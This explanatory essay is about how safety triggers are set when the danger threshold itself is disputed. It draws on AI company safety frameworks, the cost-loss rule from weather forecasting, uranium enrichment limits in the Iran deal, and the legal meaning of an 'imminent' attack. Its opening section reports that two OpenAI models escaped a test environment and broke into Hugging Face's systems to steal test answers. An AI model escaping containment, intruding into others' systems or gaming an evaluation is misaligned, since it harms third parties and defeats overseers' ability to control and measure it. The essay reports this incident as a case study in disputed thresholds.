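# Setting triggers for action when the danger threshold itself is disputed

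## Thresholds, triggers and two kinds of disagreement

Many safety rules set a threshold and require someone to act once it is crossed. Governments use such rules for enriched uranium, imminent armed attacks and disease outbreaks, and since 2023 AI companies have written them for models with dangerous abilities. The rules are easy to follow when everyone can see whether a case crosses the threshold, but often they cannot. Experts disagree about how likely a crossing is and about what would count as one, and the person who has to act usually cannot wait for them to settle either question.

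In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had promised in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to halt development of any model that reached the highest danger level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted outsiders who thought the two models had reached that level, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

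Johnston also saw how OpenAI could resist that reading. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody knew about) "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Johnston argued that "of all severity levels" might require more than the break-in showed, such as an exploit that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The second criterion is also open to interpretation, because somebody has to judge how well defended a company must be to count as a "hardened target".

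OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question. In August it stated that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, "High", the level below Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, then named Astra as the first model the company had ever designated Critical. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so neither of the models that attacked Hugging Face had received that rating by then. Everyone in this exchange relied on OpenAI's account of the break-in, but they disagreed about whether the incident amounted to crossing the threshold.

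### Where the danger begins and where the action begins

A *danger threshold* is the point beyond which people consider a situation unacceptably dangerous. A *trigger* is the observable condition on which somebody has decided, or promised, to act. *Structured decision making as a conceptual framework to identify thresholds for conservation* (Martin, Runge and colleagues, 2009) explains why wildlife managers should not set a trigger at the danger threshold.

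Ecological thresholds are facts about nature, such as the point at which a modest change in rainfall shifts a desert from grass to shrubs. Utility thresholds come from what people want. In one wetland example, stakeholders want a certain species to occupy at least 30% of the suitable habitat, a figure that doesn't correspond to any natural boundary. A decision threshold is a value, such as a water level, at which the manager should act differently, for example by releasing less water to farmers. A danger threshold usually mixes facts about the system with a judgement about what people can accept. A trigger is a decision threshold, and whoever sets it also has to consider factors such as which actions are available and how they will change the system.

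Confusing the threshold with the trigger can make managers act too late. A wildlife population shrinks when its growth rate is below 1, and managers commonly use that figure as both the danger threshold and the trigger. They test for a decline and step in once they have confirmed one statistically. Martin and colleagues point out that a manager who wants to keep the rate above 1 will normally have to start well before the population declines. The *safety margin* is the distance between the trigger and the point where the danger is thought to begin.

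Often nobody can observe a danger until it is too late, so people use a *stand-in measure*, something easier to observe that they hope moves with the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a stand-in combined with a margin. In February 2026 OpenAI treated this coding model as High in cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could remove the bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks from growing in scale. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It relied on three benchmarks: professional hacking puzzles, a set of flawed web applications to break into, and simulated networks to attack from end to end. OpenAI holds that a model with High ability would pass all three, but that a model could pass them and still fail against a target with real defences. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, and OpenAI applied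 its safeguards for High models because it could no longer rule out that level of ability. It calls these pass marks "canary thresholds". They put the trigger on the cautious side of the danger threshold, provided any dangerous model would pass the benchmarks, though nobody can say how wide the margin is.

Any trigger can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is acting when there was no danger, and a *missed danger* is failing to act when there was. Moving the trigger further from the danger threshold reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms.

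### Disputes about probability and disputes about definition

The same coding model set off a dispute that involved both kinds of disagreement. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when that ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy.

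The first half of that reply is part of a *definition dispute*, in which people disagree about what the threshold is, so the same facts count as a crossing for some and not for others. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous", but Calvin found nothing ambiguous in the same documents. The claim about the model's autonomy is part of a *probability dispute*, in which people agree on the threshold but disagree about how likely it is that something has crossed it or will. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that the company could not prove the ability was absent.

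A good test of long-range autonomy would do much to settle the second argument, but no test of the model would help settle the first, which is about what a sentence in a policy requires. That sentence mattered because SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish and carries fines that could reach millions of dollars.

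Climate policy has the same mixture of disagreements. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments pledged to try to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. RealClimate's *1.5ºC and all that* (2025) puts the average for 2024 at about 1.55 ± 0.13°C, so there is some ordinary doubt about whether that year was above 1.5°C. But the agreement does not define "pre-industrial" (most scientists now use 1850 to 1900), and it is ambiguous about what counts as exceeding the limit. The United Nations' *1.5°C fast facts* treats the goal as an average over decades, so a single hot year is a warning but does not mean the goal has been missed. Someone could therefore be certain that 2024 was above 1.5°C and still consistently deny that the world had exceeded the limit.

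Some disputes over definitions may be merely verbal, while others arise because a word is vague, and the difference affects how to resolve them. Such disputes also occur outside politics and company policy. *Identifying ecological thresholds for regulating human activity* argues that conservation science has no clear, universally accepted definition of an ecological threshold, and that this limits how far regulators can rely on one.

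### Why draw a line at all

Harm usually rises gradually. Samantha Burgess of the European weather centre ECMWF said in the Cyprus Mail's *2025 was the world’s third warmest year on record* (2026) that "1.5 C is not a cliff edge" and that every fraction of a degree matters.

When a manager doesn't know where a threshold lies, the estimated risk of crossing it rises gradually, even if the threshold itself is sharp. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* illustrates this with a variable that runs from 0 to 1. If the manager knows that an ecosystem collapses at exactly 0.5, stopping a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a collapse that would otherwise be certain. If 0.5 is only a best guess within a wide range of possibilities, stopping the same rise cuts the chance of collapse by about 4%. One commenter, Thomas Brinsmead, objected that this reasoning might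 make people too relaxed, since a sensible person picking berries near a cliff in fog stays well back. The two points are compatible, because even when the risk rises gradually, a worse collapse makes it sensible to stop further from the likely threshold.

If expected harm rises gradually, any cutoff is to some extent arbitrary, but there are still good reasons to set one. Judging each case on its merits takes time and expertise, which are scarce in an emergency, and a cutoff lets people do most of the hard thinking beforehand. It also helps when several parties have to act together. A government that cuts its emissions alone bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, and if every government had its own limit for tolerable warming, each could wait for the others to reach theirs. A shared number gives them a common basis for plans and complaints, even if the harm at 1.49°C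 and at 1.51°C is nearly the same.

If a company promises to stop "when the danger is too great", it is almost impossible for an outsider to show that it has broken the promise. This is presumably part of why the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that the AI company Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". It can be hard to meet both criteria, because the things that are easy to count tend to be stand-ins for the risk, and the risk itself is hard to count. Even a checkable promise binds a company only until the company changes it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, just as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

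All of these are reasons to have some line. They do not say where it should go.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have an answer that goes back at least to Anders Ångström in 1922. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets it out for someone who fears a particular event, such as ice on a road. Protecting against the event costs C, whether or not the event then happens. Going unprotected costs nothing if it does not happen and L if it does. Let p be the probability of the event. Over many such occasions, protecting costs C each time, and not protecting costs pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

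act if p > C / L

The probability at which to act is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents, which is only part of the total loss if the protection is partly effective. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (2025) notes that studies of the value of forecasts still use simple decision tasks of this kind.

In practice the ratio is often low. Richardson collected studies that put it at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins, and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.02 should protect the trees when the chance of damage is 3%, and will nearly always find afterwards that the trees would have been fine without protection.

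Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run up the hill, and a wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio is 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false without any mistake on his part. The villagers in the fable stop coming long before that. Roulston and Smith therefore assume that people become less willing to respond as false alarms become more common, which raises the probability at which it is best to warn. In their simplest version, where protection costs very little, that probability rises to 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. A trigger that depends on other people's cooperation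 may have to be higher than the ratio alone suggests, which means missing more dangers.

The rule assumes that people can put costs and losses on one scale and that they care only about the average result, which is a strange attitude to a loss that could happen only once. It also needs a single value of p, which is what people in a probability dispute disagree about. Less obviously, p and L have to describe the same event, so changing the definition of the event changes both.

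### Two analysts

Suppose an action costs 10 units and completely removes the loss. Two analysts advise on whether to take it. Analyst A defines the danger threshold broadly enough that fairly mild trouble counts as crossing it, while Analyst B counts only a catastrophe.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a crossing | broad | narrow |
| Probability of a crossing | 0.6 | 0.02 |
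| Loss if there is one | 5 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss without action | 3 | 20 |
| Cost of acting | 10 | 10 |
| Worth acting? | no | yes |

A thinks the situation has probably crossed the threshold but would not act, because that would mean spending 10 to avoid an expected loss of 3. B thinks it has almost certainly not crossed the threshold but would act. Whether the threshold has been crossed is a separate question from whether to act.

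The ratios show how firm each position is. B's ratio is 10/1,000, or 0.01, so B would be indifferent if evidence halved B's probability. A's ratio is 10/5, or 2, and no probability is higher than 1, so A would not act even if the crossing were certain. A committee could therefore spend a month establishing whether A's threshold had been crossed without changing A's advice. Suppose a third analyst shares B's definition and estimate of the loss but puts the probability at 0.005. That analyst gets an expected loss of 5 and advises against acting. The analyst and B disagree only about the probability, so they know to look next for evidence about it.

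A and B also disagree about the stakes, though this isn't obvious from their numbers. A catastrophe would normally count as a crossing under a broad definition as well as a narrow one. If A accepted B's figures, the catastrophe alone would add 20 to the expected loss, and the average loss per crossing on A's definition would be at least 20/0.6, or about 33, instead of 5. So either A does not believe B's estimate or A has left the catastrophe out of the sum. Anyone taking advice from both should find out which before trying to combine their views.

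OpenAI kept the two questions apart in its handling of Astra. On 7 August 2026 it could say only that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had tied its promise to halt to the word "Critical", so the outsiders had to argue about whether that word applied to the models that broke into Hugging Face.

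## Enriched uranium: a measurable line set below the weapon

Nuclear inspectors can measure in a laboratory how much of the uranium in a sample is the isotope uranium-235. Outsiders trying to decide whether OpenAI's models had become "Critical", by contrast, had to argue about what makes a target "hardened". Governments have set several enrichment thresholds, all of which a country would reach before it had a finished weapon. They rarely disagree about the measurements, but they disagree a great deal about which threshold matters.

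### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share. A plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it through rows of centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes a little further. Nuclear power stations typically run on uranium enriched to about 4%, while bomb designers prefer 90% or more.

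These percentages are a misleading guide to how far uranium is from 90%. In a sample of 140 atoms of natural uranium, one is uranium-235. The plant has to remove about 115 of the others to reach 4%, 20 more to reach 20%, and fewer than four more to reach 90%.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and the fractions of uranium-235 in them are f, p and w. The standard formula is:

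separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The table applies the formula to 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, for a plant whose waste is 0.3% uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | Uranium needed at that level | Share of the work already done |
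|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 64% |
| 5% | 530 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% |

The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the waste, but arms-control specialists also usually say that nine-tenths of the work is done by 20% enrichment. An owner who further enriches an existing stock doesn't have to repeat the work already done on it.

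### Twenty per cent, ninety per cent and 25 kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, divides uranium into two categories at 20% enrichment. It calls uranium below that level low-enriched and "indirect-use", because a state would have to enrich it further to make a bomb. Uranium at or above 20% is highly enriched and "direct-use". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes an account that traces these categories to the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980.

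The less enriched the uranium, the more of it an explosive chain reaction needs. At around 20%, the amount is hundreds of kilograms, which is too heavy for a practical weapon. This amount changes gradually with enrichment, with no sharp break at 20%, so the same reasoning could support a somewhat higher or lower figure.

The 90% line reflects what weapon designers prefer, but a bomb can use less enriched uranium. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged about 80%. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes uranium at 60% as nearly weapons grade, but in the IAEA's categories it crossed the important boundary at 20%, where uranium counts as highly enriched.

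The agency also has to decide how much material matters, which it measures in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is set at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. People commonly take it to mean enough for one bomb like that dropped on Nagasaki, which held about 6 kg of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the figures include an allowance for material lost in processing and manufacture. They are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

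That work also argues that the figures are far too large. Analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had made their own estimates of how much material a bomb requires, and they wanted the IAEA to cut its quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about the bomb. The government experts who recommended the IAEA's figures assumed a state's first weapon, built without experience, whereas a skilled designer who accepts a smaller explosion needs much less material. Lower figures would be hard to enforce, because measurement error alone can exceed a kilogram in a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium a year.

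The quantities are also odd. Just below the 20% boundary, 375 kg of uranium contains about 75 kg of uranium-235, which counts as one significant quantity. *Adequacy* calculates that enriching it further would yield 79 to 80 kg of much purer uranium, enough for about three significant quantities of the highly enriched kind.

Finally, inspectors need a deadline for detecting missing material. A document from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists the IAEA's goals as one month for direct-use material that has not been in a reactor, three months for direct-use material that has, and a year for indirect-use material. The deadlines roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. For fresh highly enriched uranium, this conversion may take only a week or a few weeks, so even a monthly check could come too late.

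The 20% boundary is therefore much sharper in the rules than in physical terms. A state that goes from 19.9% to 20.1% has barely moved closer to a bomb, but the amount of uranium-235 that inspectors worry about falls from 75 kg to 25 kg, and their deadline shrinks from a year to a month.

### A treaty that does not define the weapon

None of these numbers appears in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty defines neither "nuclear weapon" nor "manufacture". It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but this definition only sorts the treaty's members into two groups.

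American senators asked about the gap before they voted on the treaty. William Foster, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered in July 1968 that no general definition could deal with every case, but he offered some guidance. Facts showing that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing a component useful only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would not, as long as it was under safeguards (the accounting and inspection that the treaty requires).

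Lawyers would call Foster's test a standard, because someone has to judge each case as it arises. The 20% boundary is a rule, because its content is fixed in advance. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. A state could accumulate a large stock of highly enriched uranium under inspection without manufacturing anything in Foster's sense, while another could break the treaty without enriching any uranium, by machining a part that fits only a bomb. Foster's criteria also don't directly bind anyone else, since they are one government's explanation of the treaty to its own legislature.

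### The 2015 deal and its one-year margin

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal avoided having to say when manufacture begins. American officials started from *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it ignored all limits. They estimated it at two to three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year, so that inspectors could detect an attempt and governments could agree on a response.

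Iran agreed in the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. For the first ten years, it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of an old model, the IR-1.

A rough calculation shows how these limits produce a year:

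1. One batch of weapons-grade uranium, with 25 kg of uranium-235 in it, takes about 5,360 units of separative work from natural uranium.
2. Starting from 3.67%, it takes only about 1,920 units, but needs 740 kg of feed.
3. Iran's permitted stock would supply 203 kg of that feed. The plant would have to make the rest from natural uranium, which brings the total to about 4,400 units.
4. An IR-1 does somewhat less than one unit a year. At 0.87 units each, 5,060 machines do about 4,400 units a year.

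Before the deal, Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium and was running roughly 10,000 of these centrifuges. By the same arithmetic, 1,920 units of enrichment work at 8,700 a year would take a little under three months, in line with the official estimate.

None of the limits marks a point where danger begins. They work as a set, and the negotiators could have reached a one-year breakout time with a different set. If they had left the stockpile uncapped, for instance, they would have had to cut the number of centrifuges to about 2,200. An enrichment level is a proxy, like the computing power that some governments use in rules for AI, but here people had at least worked out how the proxy related to breakout time, which they cared about.

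That relation depends on the disputed significant quantity. If a bomb needs only an eighth as much uranium-235, as the NRDC's analysts argued, Iran's permitted stock would be more than enough feed. The remaining enrichment work would fall to about 240 units, and the breakout time would fall from a year to about three weeks. The time falls by much more than a factor of eight because Iran would no longer have to start from natural uranium. Breakout time under the same deal would therefore vary greatly with the designer's skill and the size of the bomb.

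Breakout time also leaves out the time needed to build the weapon itself. After enriching the uranium, a state has to turn it into metal, shape it and build an explosive package around it, which might take months or a year. The calculation covers only the plants inspectors know about. The deal addressed hidden plants separately by giving the IAEA wider access, including to the workshops where Iran made centrifuges.

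### Between the line and the bomb

The line worked while the deal held. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and Iran was still keeping to them when the United States withdrew in May 2018. When Iran later crossed the line, nobody had to infer it from ambiguous evidence. Iran passed both 300 kg and 3.67% in July 2019 and announced that it had done so. It reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April.

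According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level. At 60%, the stock held about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. A report carried by the Indian site ThePrint accordingly describes it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Measured by the NRDC's smaller quantity, the same stock would amount to about 85 significant quantities.

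Iran's 60% uranium needed very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Each 42 kg batch needs about 126 more units of enrichment work, which even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed by the deal could do in ten or eleven days. By June 2025 Iran had many better ones. Its 6,024 kg of uranium enriched up to 5% could supply at most eleven more batches, each needing about twelve times as much work.

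By then people were using at least four descriptions of what would make Iran's programme intolerable.

| What counts as the danger | Evidence from before the June 2025 strikes | Had Iran crossed the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding enough material | About ten significant quantities at 60% | Yes |
| Short breakout time | Days, by the arithmetic above | Yes, if the limit is a year |
| Short time to a finished weapon | Three to six months, in one report of US intelligence | Depends on the limit |
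| A decision to build a weapon | US intelligence found none | No |

The last row comes from Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) reports her 2025 testimony that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". She also testified that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed that assessment, saying "She's wrong." They may well have disagreed about the intelligence, but someone who accepted all of Gabbard's testimony could still have thought Iran too close to a weapon, because knowing whether Iran has decided to build one reveals little about how long it would take once it decided.

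The IAEA applied another test, which was whether it could verify that Iran's programme was peaceful. UN News (2025) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board he could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran resolved the outstanding questions. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This is weaker than a finding that Iran had diverted material, and the board left open whether Iran had a bomb programme.

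Reported estimates also confused the definitions. In May 2026 several outlets relayed a Reuters report on American intelligence. RBC-Ukraine's *US Intelligence says strikes failed to slow Iran nuclear program* (2026) reported that before the 2025 war Iran would have needed three to six months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) gave the same figure as the time needed to build a bomb. The second reading fits the stockpile better, because Iran needed only days to finish enriching the uranium it already had at 60%, so most of the three to six months must have been for other work.

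The American strikes of June 2025 lengthened that estimate. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) puts it at up to a year, and adds that the new war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, had not changed it. According to Time (2026), President Trump gave a much shorter estimate in March, telling congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Gabbard's written testimony that month stated that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. Two weeks would have been a reasonable, even generous, estimate of the time to enrich one bomb's worth of material in early June 2025, when the plants were running. But two weeks to a finished weapon in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the intelligence. This does not settle whether the threat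 was "imminent", and so whether the attacks were lawful.

### The stockpile after the inspectors left

Before the war, the IAEA could account for Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. It withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it terminated in November. By June 2026, the IAEA could not provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile.

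The situation had hardly improved by late November 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. The highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but it had not been able to check this uranium for about 17 months.

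An enrichment plant at Isfahan adds to the uncertainty. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

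These gaps matter because Iran has already done much of the work of enriching its stockpile. A hidden plant with 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges would need about six years to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, if the centrifuges lasted that long. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, it would need about eight weeks, and Iran's newer models would be faster. Bombing the large plants removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but Iran would need much less if the stockpile survived, and the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it did.

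At the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim of the attacks for their effects. Press TV is Iranian state media, but the argument has some force because bombing prevented the inspections planned for 13 June. It is less convincing as an explanation of why inspectors have also been unable to visit most of the undamaged sites.

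One remedy would be to reverse the enrichment by diluting the uranium. In June 2026, AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft memorandum that would require Iran to do at least this. Mixing the 60% material with natural uranium to bring it down to 3.67% would raise the work remaining for each bomb about fifteenfold. But no final settlement followed. In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would "not remove a single atom" of enriched material, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That refusal concerns sending uranium abroad, so Iran could still dilute the material at home, provided inspectors could watch.

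### What the low line bought

The best argument for a limit like 3.67% is that people can detect a breach while it is still fairly harmless. A country that reaches 4.5% has no bomb and, under the deal's other limits, would need most of a year to make the material for one. Other governments can respond in a mild, reversible way. The country can also retreat without giving up much, as Iran did in late 2015 when it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. Both options had become much harder by the time Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

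A low line also catches activities with an innocent explanation. The Tehran Research Reactor runs on 20% fuel, so crossing 3.67% is poor evidence that a country wants a bomb. Innocent explanations are much less plausible at 60%, but by then about 98% of the enrichment work is done. Raising the line would therefore reduce false alarms but remove nearly all the time to respond. The deal kept the low line and made an exception for the reactor, which could receive 20% fuel from abroad under monitoring. Making an exception is often better than raising a limit for everybody, though someone has to anticipate which exceptions will be needed.

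Having a measurable limit did not settle how to respond when Iran exceeded it. After July 2019 everyone agreed that Iran was over the limits, but they disagreed about who had broken the deal first. Iran presented its steps as an answer to the American withdrawal and the return of sanctions. The deal contained a procedure for restoring earlier United Nations resolutions, but Britain, France and Germany completed it only in September 2025, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and three months after the bombing. Those resolutions, whose return Iran rejects, permit no enrichment at all. The IAEA cannot verify compliance with them, because it would have to establish that no enrichment is going on at sites it cannot enter.

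A limit on enrichment also could not settle disagreements about a state that had gone well beyond it. At 3.67%, governments could support the same limit whether they feared Iran's material, its breakout time or its intentions. At 60%, those different concerns no longer led to the same conclusion. Inspectors could measure the uranium, but a sample of gas cannot show whether a state has decided to build a weapon, and much of the work that follows such a decision can be done in small workshops. Governments then had to rely on intelligence agencies for the facts that mattered most, and outsiders could not check the agencies' claims.

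## "Imminent" threats in the law of self-defence

International law sets no numerical threshold, such as an enrichment level or a breakout time, for when a government may attack a country whose weapons programme it fears. Unless an attack has already begun, the usual test is whether one is "imminent", and lawyers have disagreed for decades about what that means. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, and again from February 2026, many lawyers agreed on the basic facts but disagreed about whether the strikes were lawful.

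### The Caroline and Article 51

On the night of 29 December 1837, a British force from Upper Canada crossed the Niagara River into New York, set fire to an American steamboat called the Caroline and sent it drifting towards the falls. The boat had been supplying rebels against British rule, who held an island on the Canadian side. At least one American died. According to *The case of Alexander McLeod*, the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada, Sir Francis Bond Head, defended the raid as necessary self-defence. John Forsyth, the American secretary of state, replied that the facts in his possession ruled this out.

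The quarrel intensified again when New York arrested McLeod, a Canadian, and charged him with murder for his alleged part in the raid. In April 1841 Forsyth's successor, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British envoy that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. He also asked why they could not have waited for daylight, or simply seized the boat. Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to settle this and other disputes, accepted the test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it. Webster disagreed but dropped the matter after Ashburton expressed regret that Britain had not apologised at the time.

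Webster's formula does not contain the word "imminent". The rebels had also started fighting before the raid, so the case is an odd precedent for striking before any attack, but governments and lawyers used it as one. JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, notes that Britain relied on the same doctrine in an 1893 arbitration over seal hunting.

Article 51 of the UN Charter (1945) protects the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and requires states to report their use of it to the Security Council immediately. Taken literally, it lets a state respond only once an attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers argue that the word "inherent" preserved an older right to forestall an attack that is about to start, and that Webster's formula is the test for using it. The Law Gazette points out that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the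 UN's main court, has never ruled on whether such anticipatory self-defence is lawful.

### Osirak, the Danube and the years after 2001

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was about to start up. Israel argued that it had to strike before the reactor held nuclear fuel, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously and "strongly" condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

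They had different reasons, however. Britain's ambassador said that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity, which was Webster's test. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, based her government's view solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes a broader American position that the ability to destroy another state is not enough to justify a defensive attack on the state that has it. The vote showed that the whole Council thought this strike unlawful but did not establish what would have made it lawful.

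The ICJ discussed the meaning of "imminent" in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project and pleaded ecological necessity, a different defence from self-defence. The judges took "imminence" to mean immediacy or proximity, which requires much more than a possibility. But they added that a distant peril could be imminent once it was shown to be certain and inevitable. Hungary lost, partly because the dangers it described were uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them.

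The US National Security Strategy of 2002 observed that lawyers had traditionally looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as a sign of an imminent threat. Because terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no such warning, the Bush administration wanted to adapt the concept. It argued that the case for acting early grows with the size of the threat, even when nobody knows where or when the enemy will attack.

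Two years later, a High-level Panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that a state may use proportionate force against an imminent attack that it cannot otherwise deflect. The panel then considered threats that are real but not yet imminent, such as a state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. It wanted anyone with good evidence of such a threat to take the case to the Security Council, which can authorise force. It rejected states acting alone against these threats, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

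In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups such as terrorist organisations. He proposed judging whether an attack is imminent by all the relevant circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would continue a pattern of armed activity
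- the likely scale of the harm if nobody acts
- the chance of a later opportunity to act effectively with less harm to others

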